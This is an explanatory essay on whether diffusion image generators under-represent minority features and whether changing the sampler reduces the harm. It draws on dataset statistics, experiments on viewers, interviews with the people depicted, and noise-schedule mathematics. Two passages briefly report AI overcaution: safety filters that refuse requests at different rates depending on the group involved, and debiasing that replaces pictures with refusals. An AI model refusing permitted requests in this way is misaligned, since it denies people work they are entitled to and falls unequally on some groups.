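# Under-representation of minority features by generative models, and whether changing the sampler reduces the harm

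## What it means for a generative model to under-represent a minority

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new examples of the same kind. Some image generators take no instructions and produce pictures like those in the collection. Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. A model under-represents a group or feature by showing it less often, or less well, than some standard requires. Most research on the problem concerns pictures of people.

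Researchers who build samplers and researchers who study fairness often mean different things by "minority", and they measure "bias" against different standards. A method can therefore succeed by one group's definition and do nothing about the other group's concern.

### Long-tailed data

Most large datasets are long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of example are very common and a great many are rare. One example is CelebA, a standard test set in this field. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) describes it as 202,599 celebrity photographs from online media, each with 40 yes-or-no labels for things like smiling, grey hair or a necktie. Around 77% of the pictures show young people, according to *Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation* (2023). According to the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja, only 13,193 show eyeglasses (6.5%), 9,817 a hat (4.8%) and 4,547 a bald head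 (2.2%). Combinations of labels are rarer still, so a model may have thousands of faces with glasses to learn from but far fewer that also have grey hair and a hat.

### How a diffusion model works

Many current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take real images and spoil them with noise, using a one-line recipe:

x_t = √α_t·x_0 + √(1−α_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is random noise of the same size, and x_t is the noisy image at step t. The developers fix the values of α_t in advance, and they fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. When α_t is 0.81, the formula multiplies the image by 0.9 and the noise by about 0.44, and a viewer would still recognise a face. When α_t is 0.01, the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.995, and little of the face remains.

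The developers train a neural network on many of these mixtures, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its estimate of the noise is close to the noise they added. The negative of that estimate, divided by √(1−α_t), approximates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise and the program removes some of it. In many versions, the program then adds a little fresh noise before the next step. Early diffusion models needed about a thousand steps to make an image, but later procedures need as few as twenty.

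Even with perfect estimates and fine enough steps, a model would produce rare features only as often as they appear in the training data, so six or seven faces in a hundred would wear glasses. Um, Lee and Ye (2023) point out in *Don't Play Favorites* that collecting even a handful of unusual images this way can take a lot of computing time and sorting by hand. They also argue, using Tweedie's formula for the best average guess at the clean image, that the network's estimates favour common features.

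### Weights and sampler

A generative model's output depends on its weights and on the sampler, the procedure that uses them to generate images. The network learns the weights during training, and they stay fixed afterwards. The sampler's settings include the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise and the strength of guidance. Guidance is an extra term that pushes the image towards a chosen property, such as a match with the prompt. In a common form of guidance, the network makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. Stronger guidance tends to produce images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

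In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) separated the sampler's effect from the model's by holding a trained model fixed and varying only the sampler's settings. They looked at attributes that are correlated in the training data but not inherently linked, such as a profession and a gender. Some settings strengthened the association in the output and others weakened it. A toy experiment in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026), which used coloured handwritten digits with training shares of red between 20% and 80%, is consistent with this. The generated shares differed from the training shares by 2 percentage points with guidance off, and the gap widened as guidance increased. A statement like "4% of this model's doctors are women" is therefore incomplete without the sampler's settings.

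Remedies can be divided the same way. A training correction changes the data, the training objective or the weights themselves. A sampler correction changes only how the program generates output, so it is easy to try for anyone who can run the model and change its settings. The worry is that it leaves the weights behind the skewed output unchanged.

### Three meanings of "minority"

In the literature on samplers, a minority sample is an image or other data point that has low probability under a model or dataset. *Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) defines minority generation as drawing realistic examples whose probability density under the model falls below a small threshold. In its toy example, one of two concentric rings has a tenth as many points as the other, and an ordinary diffusion sampler places an even smaller share of points on the sparse ring than the data has. The definition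 doesn't refer to people, so a portrait can count as a minority sample because of odd lighting or a tilted head.

A minority feature is an attribute that is rare in the training data. Eyeglasses and hats are the usual examples from CelebA. *RAIGen* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a minority attribute as one that is rare in the model's output for a given prompt, even if it is common in the training data. The paper gives the example of the prompt "teacher". LAION-5B, the huge set of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion, contains nearly equal numbers of male and female teachers, but the generated teachers are heavily skewed by gender. This definition excludes attributes that the model never produces.

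A marginalised group is a set of people at a social disadvantage, whether or not they are rare in anyone's data.

These meanings do not always apply together. Glasses and hats are rare in CelebA, but wearing them is not a sign of disadvantage. Women make up about 58% of CelebA, but text-to-image models rarely show them in many occupations. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran 3,217 gender-neutral prompts through five open models, generating 200 images per prompt with each model. The images showed almost only men in most occupations. Women made up about 1% of the people in construction jobs and about 96% of those in nursing jobs.

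A group can be numerous in a dataset and still be labelled unequally. In CelebA, annotators gave the "Attractive" label to women more often than to men, but Park and He found that a set of traits related to ageing and masculinity counted far more heavily against women who had them than against men who did. The label for sex is also someone's impression of a photograph. It has only two values, so counting CelebA's labels cannot show whether non-binary people are missing.

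Confusing the meanings can have perverse results. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) tabulates a set of face images with the same kind of labels, and women are only 21% of the faces with glasses and 30% of those with hats. Suppose CelebA has the same proportions, and a sampler raises the share of faces with glasses from 6.5% to 20% without changing the mix of men and women among faces with glasses or among faces without. Women's share of the output then falls from 58% to about 53%, so the sampler does what its designers wanted but reduces the share of the group that a fairness advocate might have had in mind.

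### Copying, amplification and poor quality

Sometimes a model under-represents a minority only because its training data does. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on CelebA with no prompts and no guidance, and compared how often each attribute appeared in 10,000 generated faces and in real ones. The average difference was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, and at least 3.25 points for attributes without a clear boundary. They connect the larger difference to the classifier that labelled the images, because many faces were so close to its cut-off that a slight shift could change their labels. A model this close to its data is doing what its developers trained it to do, so an objection to how rarely a minority appears in its output is an objection to the dataset.

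Bias amplification is a different failure, in which the model shows a majority feature more often than its training data did. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives the standard example. Women were 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption but 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion generated. Much of the gap arose because people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected, whereas the test prompts never mentioned it. For example, captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among the training images of engineers whose captions left gender out, women were also 10%.

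Across all occupations in the study, amplification averaged 12.57 points on the naive comparison. It fell to 4.35 when Seshadri and colleagues compared the prompts with similarly worded, gender-free captions, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The effect also varies by occupation. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's gender skew was stronger than LAION-5B's for firefighters, about equal for coaches and weaker for designers.

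Girrbach and colleagues use "amplification" for occupations where the models' output is more lopsided than the US workforce. This comparison cannot show whether the models exaggerated an imbalance in their training data or reproduced data that were already lopsided. Roos and colleagues object to this use of the term because the two possibilities call for different remedies.

A model can also under-represent a group that does appear in its output, by depicting it badly. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls this fidelity bias. Its examples include images in which the generator gave white torsos Black limbs. Lack of variety is harder to spot, and counting how often the group appears would miss it. *Inclusive GAN* (Yu et al., 2020) tested GANs, an older family of image generators, and scored them on rare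 subgroups of CelebA alone. One of its measures was recall, roughly the share of the real images' variety that a model can reproduce. On held-out photographs of bald people, a standard model scored 0.42, while the paper's own version, trained to cover bald faces, scored 0.81 with slightly lower realism.

### The choice of target share

A model under-represents a group when the group appears in a smaller share of its outputs than it should, so measuring under-representation requires a target share. Smith and colleagues find that some researchers aim for an equal split regardless of real-world numbers, while others aim for the group's real-world share, usually taken from labour statistics or a census. Another standard in their survey, equal quality for every group, doesn't set a target share. Researchers who study amplification use the group's share in the training data.

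Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target distribution. For the prompt "doctor", their system can aim for a uniform mix of skin tones, a mix that matches published figures on the profession in the United States or worldwide, or a mix the user specifies. They decline to say which target is correct and ask only that people state their target openly.

How much a model under-represents a group depends on whether its output is compared with the dataset or with the real population. Suppose that women are 10% of the doctors in a dataset's pictures, 4% of the doctors in a model's pictures, and 40% of real doctors.

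| Target share for women | Model's total shortfall | Part that lies in the data | Part that is amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the data (10%) | 6 points | 0 points | 6 points |
| Share of real doctors (40%) | 36 points | 30 points | 6 points |
| Equal split (50%) | 46 points | 40 points | 6 points |

The model's bias can correctly be given as 6, 36 or 46 points, depending on the share it is compared with. Amplification, the difference between the model's bias and the data's, is 6 points whichever target is used. Zhang and colleagues give the general reason. If bias is a group's share minus its ideal share, the ideal share cancels when one bias is subtracted from the other. When the target is the group's share of the real profession, the training data already accounts for 30 of the model's 36 points of bias.

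A sampler correction that fully undid the amplification would raise the share of women to 10%, which matches the data but is still 30 points short of 40%. To reach 40%, the sampler would have to generate women four times as often as they appear in the data, and someone would have to choose and justify that figure.

A drop from 10% in the data to 4% in the model's images is only six percentage points, but it means that women appear two-fifths as often. If each image independently has probability q of showing a woman, the chance that a batch of M images includes at least one is 1−(1−q)^M, a formula that appears in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). For four pictures of doctors, that chance is 15% at the model's share, 34% at the data's share and 87% at the real share.

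The 4% figure is also less reliable than it seems because the wording of a prompt can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue that fairness results obtained with different prompts, sampler settings or scoring methods are often not comparable, and that researchers should publish those choices with their results.

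Even an accurate measurement of the shortfall leaves open the two questions that make it important: whether under-representation causes harm, and whether correcting the sampler can reduce that harm without changing the model's weights.

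## The fairness argument, and what studies of people show

The fairness argument for generating more minority examples has four premises:

1. Generative models omit minority features, or show them too rarely.
2. The omission harms the people who have those features.
3. Generating more examples with those features would reduce the harm.
4. A sampler can produce the extra examples from an existing model.

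If all four are true, anyone who runs an image generator has a reason to change its sampler. Researchers can test the claims about models by generating pictures and counting them. They need evidence about people to test the claims about harm, which papers on samplers tend to discuss only briefly.

In a single sentence of their introduction, Um and colleagues write that adding rare examples promotes fairness and mention "social vulnerabilities often associated with minority instances", without citing any research on people in support. Later they describe the network's preference for common features as a fairness problem, but the rare features they name in CelebA are eyeglasses and hats.

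Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, are more tentative. After listing data augmentation, robustness testing and creative work as uses for their sampler, they add that it "may also help improve fairness and inclusivity" in tasks that rely on generated images. The sampler measures rarity with a separate image-recognition network instead of the generator's own probabilities. By this measure, 60% of the 25 rarest pictures in a standard collection of small photographs were birds and 24% were planes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. With text prompts, the sampler produced elderly women in military dress and African-American baseball players. It can therefore add people from marginalised groups, but only where they happen to be unusual by that measure. Park and Um also warn that anyone could reverse the guidance to get more typical pictures, which might reinforce existing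 biases.

The argument also conflates two meanings of "minority". A model may omit anything rare in its data, but the claim about harm is plausible only for features that mark out a marginalised group. The argument therefore works only for features that are rare and also mark out such a group, as a prosthetic limb does.

Even among social groups, under-representation varies. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL from the prompt "a photo of a person" and compared them with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B. Men were half of the faces in the data and 65% of the generated ones, so women appeared less often in the output than in the data. White people's share fell from 63% in the data to 47% in the output. Black people made up 33% of the output, a larger share than in the data,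 while only 3% of the generated people were Asian and 5% Indian. A rule of "more minority examples" would ignore these differences between groups.

### What counts as harm

*The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, drew the standard distinction between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group fewer resources or opportunities, for instance by turning down its members' loan applications more often. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that reinforces its low standing, or fails to acknowledge the group at all. Allocative harm is usually easier to measure, because researchers can count outcomes such as loan approvals.

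Image generators rarely decide who gets anything, so the fairness argument is mostly about representational harm. But representational harm can lead to unfair allocation. An employer who has only seen pictures of male engineers might pass over a woman, and a medical classifier trained on generated scans might work badly for patients with a condition the generator rarely produced. A system can also serve some people worse by refusing their requests. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research in which language models' safety filters refused requests at different rates depending on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation involved.

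Philosophers disagree about whether a bad depiction is harmful in itself or only through its effects. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), Charles Taylor stresses that people who keep seeing a demeaning picture of their group may come to accept it, which damages their sense of themselves. Nancy Fraser argues instead that misrecognition is unjust because it denies people the standing of full participants in social life, whether or not they feel worse for it.

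Suppose a publisher illustrates a textbook with AI-generated pictures of classrooms, and none of them includes a disabled child. Suppose also that the omission changes no reader's beliefs, feelings or choices. If depictions harm people only through their effects, these pictures have harmed nobody. On a view like Fraser's, the publisher may still have wronged disabled children by presenting school as a place for other people.

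Both positions have difficulties. If only effects count, it is hard to object to any particular picture, because a single picture rarely has a detectable effect. The obvious reply is that a generator makes millions of pictures, and small effects add up. If the depiction is wrong in itself, it is unclear how many pictures would correct the wrong, or who committed it when a program draws at random from a distribution. The reply to the question of who is responsible is that developers and publishers still choose what to release.

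The disagreement matters for sampler corrections. If all the harm comes from what viewers see, a sampler that produces the right pictures reduces the harm as much as retraining the model could. But if part of the wrong lies in how a company treats a group, a company that neglected the group when it gathered its data, and added it back only at the sampling step, may still have wronged that group.

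### Experiments on viewers

Experiments can test whether skewed pictures affect the people who see them. AlDahoul and colleagues did this with AI-generated faces, as did Glickman and Sharot (2024) in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, and Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used pictures from Google's image search. The findings from image search apply to image generators only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because in both cases people look at a set of pictures that a computer has selected or made.

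| Study | Participants | Pictures | What the researchers compared | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 135 in each group that saw no pictures | Six AI-generated faces | Skewed set, inclusive set, no pictures | Straight after viewing |
| Glickman and Sharot | 100 | AI-generated financial managers | Before and after viewing; abstract patterns as a control | Straight after viewing |
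| Vlasceanu and Amodio | 130, 137 and 128 in three experiments | Image-search results for obscure trades | Mostly men, equal numbers, mostly women | Straight after viewing |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 423 | Pictures that participants found on Google | Searching for pictures, for text, or for unrelated things | Three days later |

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with US residents. In the experiment on race, participants saw images of six chefs, dietitians or journalists. The skewed set showed six White people, and the inclusive set showed one person from each of six racial categories. Participants noted each person's apparent age, gender and race, and then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are White. The other three experiments covered the share of men in three occupations, beards among Middle Eastern men, and head coverings among Middle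 Eastern women.

In all four experiments, people who saw the inclusive sets gave less stereotyped estimates than people who saw no pictures. The skewed sets made estimates more stereotyped in three of the four, but in the race experiment, seeing six White faces made no significant difference. The researchers had planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, about half a standard deviation.

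There are two reasons for caution. First, participants had to label each person's race and gender just before the final question, which draws attention to what the researchers wanted to measure. Someone scrolling past an advertisement doesn't do this. Second, a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. Only one face in six was White in the inclusive set on race, whereas most people in the US are White, so a participant who took the pictures as a guide to the workforce would have underestimated its White share.

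AlDahoul and colleagues made the inclusive pictures with versions of Stable Diffusion XL that they had trained further, rather than by changing the sampler. But viewers saw only the finished pictures, so a sampler that produced the same six faces should have had the same effect on them.

Glickman and Sharot studied a more ordinary kind of exposure. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men, far above the real share. Before seeing these headshots, participants did a task in which each trial showed photographs of six real people, and they picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. Each set had one White, one Asian and one Black man, and one woman of each race. Participants then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before the exposure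 and 38.2% after it. In a control group that viewed fractals instead, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

The exposure raised the choice of White men by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group, or 0.46 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be very small, although a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar findings. The original experiment supports the claim that skewed output affects people, but it had no balanced set of AI pictures, so it doesn't test whether a corrected generator would undo the damage.

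Vlasceanu and Amodio did include balanced sets. They chose trades that most Americans know nothing about, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), and showed people search results with either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to assume that such workers were men. Afterwards, they judged a woman more likely than a man to hold the job 58% of the time in the balanced condition and 31% in the skewed one. They also chose a female applicant over a male one more often after seeing balanced pictures. Statistically, the change in their idea of a typical worker accounted for about two-thirds of the effect on hiring.

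People in that experiment already assumed that the workers were men, and pictures showing nine men for every woman barely changed their minds, while balanced pictures did. A further experiment compared nine-to-one male sets with sets that were 70% women, and this time both shifted opinion toward the gender they showed more often. Along with the result on race from AlDahoul and colleagues, this is some of the better evidence for the premise that adding minority examples helps, because balanced pictures can shift beliefs even where skewed ones only confirm them.

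The effect is probably smaller for familiar jobs, because most people have met a nurse or a teacher, while those who have never heard of a peruker can judge only from the pictures. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on gender bias in image search, describes an experiment by Kay (2015) in which search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. The hiring choices were also hypothetical.

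Guilbeault and colleagues had a nationally representative US sample search Google for either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, then rate how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), associations were 0.06 stronger on average among people who had searched for pictures. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text and −0.62 after pictures. In a similar experiment with 459 people, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, searching for pictures of occupations increased age-related gender bias in both beliefs and hiring preferences.

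Three days later, participants took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair words such as those for men and science. Only the people who had searched for pictures still showed a stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat their results on implicit bias as suggestive, partly because researchers dispute the test's reliability. The difference between the picture and text groups straight after the task was also not statistically significant.

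Three days is a short time for a harm that is supposed to build up over years. Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows how long the effect of biased AI lasts, but they have evidence that it grows with repetition. In their task, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the judgement of an AI biased towards "sad". Over 300 trials, the share of groups that participants called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last; the correct figure was 50%. But that AI gave its judgement on every trial, which is quite different from showing people a stream of pictures without comment. Outside the laboratory, people also see real accountants and chefs.

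Labelling pictures as AI-generated may not help much. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that a computer had made the faces and others that an artist had, and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. In the task with happy and sad faces, Glickman and Sharot found that people picked up more of the bias when they believed the answers came from an AI than from a person. People may also not notice the influence. In another task, participants thought an accurate algorithm had affected them more than a biased one, when both had affected them equally.

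Together, the experiments support the modest claim that skewed sets of pictures can push beliefs towards a stereotype and balanced sets can push them away from it, at least briefly. They are weaker evidence of harm. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow depictions could lower people's self-esteem or discourage them from entering a profession, but their participants estimated percentages about other people. A study of how the pictures affect the people they depict would need to ask those people.

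### Complaints from the people depicted

Kelly Avery Mack, Rida Qadri and colleagues held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people for their 2024 paper, *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"*. Participants kept finding the same reductive types in generated pictures of disability. They wanted systems to offer several different pictures for one prompt, so that no single image had to stand for everyone with a disability. They did not all agree about what good representation would look like, which makes it hard to define as a target.

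In an earlier study, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri and other researchers asked people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh to assess generated pictures of South Asian life. Participants complained that the models failed to produce particular cultural subjects, and that the pictures they did produce repeated familiar tropes and treated dominant groups as the default for the region. The researchers describe this as an outsider's view of South Asia.

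A model that leaves a group out needs a different remedy from one that depicts the group badly. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI*, a study of Chinese and American image generators, distinguishes representational bias (who appears) from presentation bias (how they look). In the trade press article *Working To Solve AI's Disability Bias*, Bowler (2026) writes that image models rely on a narrow set of stereotypes about disability. The article also describes an effort by Microsoft, the prosthetics company Ottobock and the AI platform Hugging Face to involve disabled people in improving the models.

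A sampler that raises a group's share of the images does not by itself make the images of that group more varied. AlDahoul and colleagues scored how similar generated faces of each race were to one another. White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least, with an average similarity of 0.61. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. After further training on varied photographs from Flickr, the score for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41. This improvement came from new data, and a sampler would have to produce the same variety from what the model had already learned.

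The people who use image generators don't always share the concerns of the people depicted. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 general users for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, recruiting them through Reddit and selecting for diversity. Participants first described or sketched what they expected from a prompt such as "a photo of a French person", then compared ordinary outputs with pictures from prompts that a language model had rewritten to avoid stereotypes. Rewriting a prompt, like changing the sampler, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

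The rewriting reduced the researchers' stereotype score by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives such as "smart". These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the same criteria guided both the rewriting and the scoring. Participants said they valued inclusivity, but they often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind. The revised pictures could also be generic and omit some of what the prompt asked for. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and matching people's expectations doesn't make a picture less stereotyped. But the findings suggest that a company that tunes its generator to please its users may undo the correction.

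### Tokenism, false pictures and unwanted attention

Critics of diversity in advertising and corporate brochures often call it tokenism, meaning that an organisation includes one or two people from a minority for appearance's sake and changes nothing else. Sampler corrections seem especially open to this charge, because a company with an almost entirely male engineering team could use one to fill its website with images of women, at no cost and without hiring anybody.

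Part of this objection is about how large a share the group gets. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's study, sets of pictures with nine men to one woman did nothing to weaken the assumption that the workers were men, but sets with equal numbers did weaken it. So a correction that takes a group from nearly absent to barely present may satisfy a checklist and have little effect on viewers. The natural response is to choose a larger share.

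A larger share doesn't address the other part of the objection, that the pictures mislead people about the company. A defender of sampler corrections can respond that the company is at fault, since it could have misled people just as well with stock photographs. The only reply I can see is that generated pictures make the deception cheaper.

If balanced pictures can change people's beliefs, they can also overcorrect them. Someone who sees pictures of equal numbers of male and female engineers every day may conclude that the profession has no gender gap left to close. Historically inaccurate pictures are an extreme case. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War.

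One reply is to use the real share as the target, which removes the falsehood but also much of the benefit, since women would remain rare in pictures of jobs where they are rare in life. Another is that many pictures aren't meant to represent statistics. An illustration in a careers leaflet shows what a reader could become, and AlDahoul and colleagues cite research suggesting that seeing women in science and engineering roles can encourage girls to enter those fields. Both replies have merit, but they imply different target shares, and a sampler cannot detect whether a user wants a careers leaflet or a chart of the workforce.

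The objection that generated images exoticise or stereotype minorities is more damaging, because it challenges the premise that more examples reduce harm. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a paper on occupational stereotypes in AI images, summarises earlier findings that generated pictures exoticise people with darker skin, and that the prompts "terrorist" and "illegal person" produce darker-skinned faces. For prompts like these, people with darker skin already appear too often. AlDahoul and colleagues generated pictures in which 88% of security guards were Black and none of the "terrorists" were White. A sampler that added minority faces regardless of the prompt would make such results worse.

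Even for a neutral prompt, showing a group more often can do more harm if the pictures stereotype it. Suppose that Middle Eastern men appear in 2% of a model's pictures, and that 95% of them have beards. A thousand pictures then include 19 bearded Middle Eastern men and one without a beard. If a sampler raises the group's share to 10% and leaves their appearance unchanged, the numbers become 95 and five, which makes both the group and the stereotype five times as visible. In the experiment on beards, seeing six pictures of bearded men was enough to raise people's estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards.

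Defenders can answer that a sampler need not copy the model's usual picture of a group. A sampler that searches for rare outputs might find the clean-shaven men, and one that sets the proportions of outputs could do so for beards as well as ethnicity. This would come closer to the variety that disabled participants in the focus groups asked for. But it would work only if the model can draw those men convincingly and someone knows which stereotypes to look for.

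Greater visibility can also bring attention that people don't want. A small religious community might prefer that strangers could not produce convincing pictures of its members, and transgender people might reasonably fear that better pictures would be used to mock them. Generated faces can also help train recognition systems that the police then use on the same group. These risks are a reason to ask the group first, which developers have no prompt to do if they define "minority" purely statistically. The risks hardly justify leaving every group out, since invisibility also harms people and a synthetic portrait usually identifies nobody.

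Finally, correcting one harm may cause another. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that some attempts to reduce bias replace stereotyped content with refusals. A generator that refused to draw Middle Eastern men would score perfectly on a count of stereotyped pictures, but it would omit these men entirely, and omission is the harm that motivates the fairness argument.

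## What mathematical theory says about how rare features are lost

Um and colleagues trace the neglect of rare features to the way a diffusion model estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. Given the score, Tweedie's formula supplies the best average estimate:

E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + (1−α_t)·score) / √α_t

The formula's estimate of the clean image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_t, weighted by their probability. Common kinds of image carry most of the weight, so the paper concludes that the estimate is biased against rare ones. It illustrates this by adding heavy noise to CelebA photographs and then applying the formula once. The estimate recovered features such as pose and gender in typical faces, but replaced the distinctive features of unusual faces with common ones.

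A dataset of single numbers, in which 90% of the "images" are +1 and 10% are −1, reproduces the effect. When α_t is 0.01, the noising recipe multiplies each number by 0.1 and adds noise about ten times as large as the result. A −1 with zero noise would land at exactly −0.1. A +1 could also land there with slightly more noise, and the bell curve makes that 0.98 times as likely. But the data contain nine times as many +1s, so the weights are 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 for +1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for −1, which makes it about 90% likely that the number started as +1. The estimate is the average, 0.898 − 0.102, or about 0.80, which is close to the majority value even though the noisy value matches the minority exactly.

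### Why the average alone does not lose the minority

An estimate of 0.80 is the average of two possible endings, +1 and −1, so the sampler may still end at −1. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, points out that if a perfect model's sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the chance that a half-finished image ends up in a given class equals the probability that the noisy image came from that class. Of 1,000 runs continued from −0.1, about 898 would end at +1 and 102 at −1. As the noise falls, the estimate moves towards whichever ending the run is approaching. For a run that has reached −0.9 when α_t is 0.81, the formula gives an estimate of −0.996.

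The whole process also preserves the proportions. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that an exact score and an exact reverse process return the data distribution, so 10% of all outputs end at −1. This is easiest to see in a sampler that adds no noise along the way, because the paths of single numbers then cannot cross. The lowest tenth of the starting values, those below about −1.28, must therefore become the lowest tenth of the outputs, the −1s.

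Tweedie's formula explains why an unusual image is hard to recover from heavy noise. Um and colleagues use this difficulty to identify unusual images and to build a sampler called minority guidance, but the formula doesn't explain bias amplification. They acknowledge in their introduction that generated samples follow the data distribution. For a model to generate a minority less often than it appears in the data, something must go wrong in learning the score or in sampling from it.

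### When an image commits to one group

Both kinds of error do much of their damage to proportions during a short part of generation. Theorists usually study this part with a Gaussian mixture, a dataset made of bell-shaped clusters, or modes, each representing one kind of image. They measure noise by a continuous time t, with α_t = e^(−2t), so generation runs from a large t down to zero.

Suppose that an image consists of N numbers and that two modes lie on opposite sides of the average image, each one unit away from it in every number. The distance from the average to either mode is then √N, because small differences in many pixels add up. Noising shrinks this distance to e^(−t)·√N, while the noise along the same line has a size of about 1. The two are equal at t = ½·log N (natural logarithm). *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (Klinger, Urfin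 and colleagues, 2026) calls this the speciation time and defines it as the point where the signal-to-noise ratio equals one. For N = 10,000 it is t ≈ 4.6, or α_t = 0.0001. Earlier in generation, the noise hides the modes and the image could still end up in either, but shortly after this point it is settled which one the image will end up in.

The example with single numbers is misleading about when the choice between the two modes is made. At α_t = 0.01, a single number could still end up in either mode, but in an image of 10,000 numbers the signal is already ten times the noise, so the mode is settled.

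Khilar measured commitment in a real model, NVIDIA's EDM, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The study paused 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted generation 12 times from each pause, and used a classifier to identify the results. The choice between vehicle and animal became fixed at about twice the noise level at which the choice of animal did. Because noise falls during generation, this means that coarse features are fixed first. By the same reasoning, a small detail like eyeglasses should be fixed late, although CIFAR-10 has no faces to test this on.

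### Losing a minority in sampling

In *Optimizing Noise Schedules of Generative Models in High Dimensions*, Aranguri, Biroli and colleagues (2025) studied a sampler that has a perfect network but takes only a few large steps. The steps were equal in size and added no fresh noise, and the data had two modes of unequal size. They proved that if the number of steps stays fixed while the data's dimension N grows, every sample ends in the larger mode, whether that mode holds 51% of the data or 99%.

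In the proof, the sampler starts from pure noise, so the denoising average, its best estimate of the clean image, is the average of the whole dataset, which lies nearer the larger mode. Suppose the modes are at +1 and −1 on a line, with shares of 90% and 10%, so that the average is at 0.8. The random starting points have a standard deviation of only about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000. If the sampler takes ten equal steps, the first moves every image a tenth of the way towards the average, a shift of about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 towards the majority. An image would have to start almost nine standard deviations from the middle to stay on the minority's side, and the later steps carry each image to the mode on whichever side it is. The average that concerns Um and colleagues can therefore eliminate a minority, but only when the sampler takes too large a step towards it.

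With smaller steps, the estimate has time to change as the image moves. Aranguri and colleagues show that equal steps recover the right shares if the number of steps grows like √N. If a sampler instead spends half its steps in the early stretch that contains the speciation time, a fixed number is enough however large N becomes. One widely used noise schedule already concentrates steps there, so complete loss should be read as a worst case rather than a description of ordinary image generators.

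A milder version of the error could go unnoticed by a developer who checks only whether the pictures look right. Dennehy and colleagues also used a perfect score, with 100 steps and noise schedules they had deliberately made worse. The shares of the two modes drifted from their true values, but the position and spread of each mode stayed accurate. Sampler settings affect proportions in trained models too. Khilar found that a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled EDM's class imbalance.

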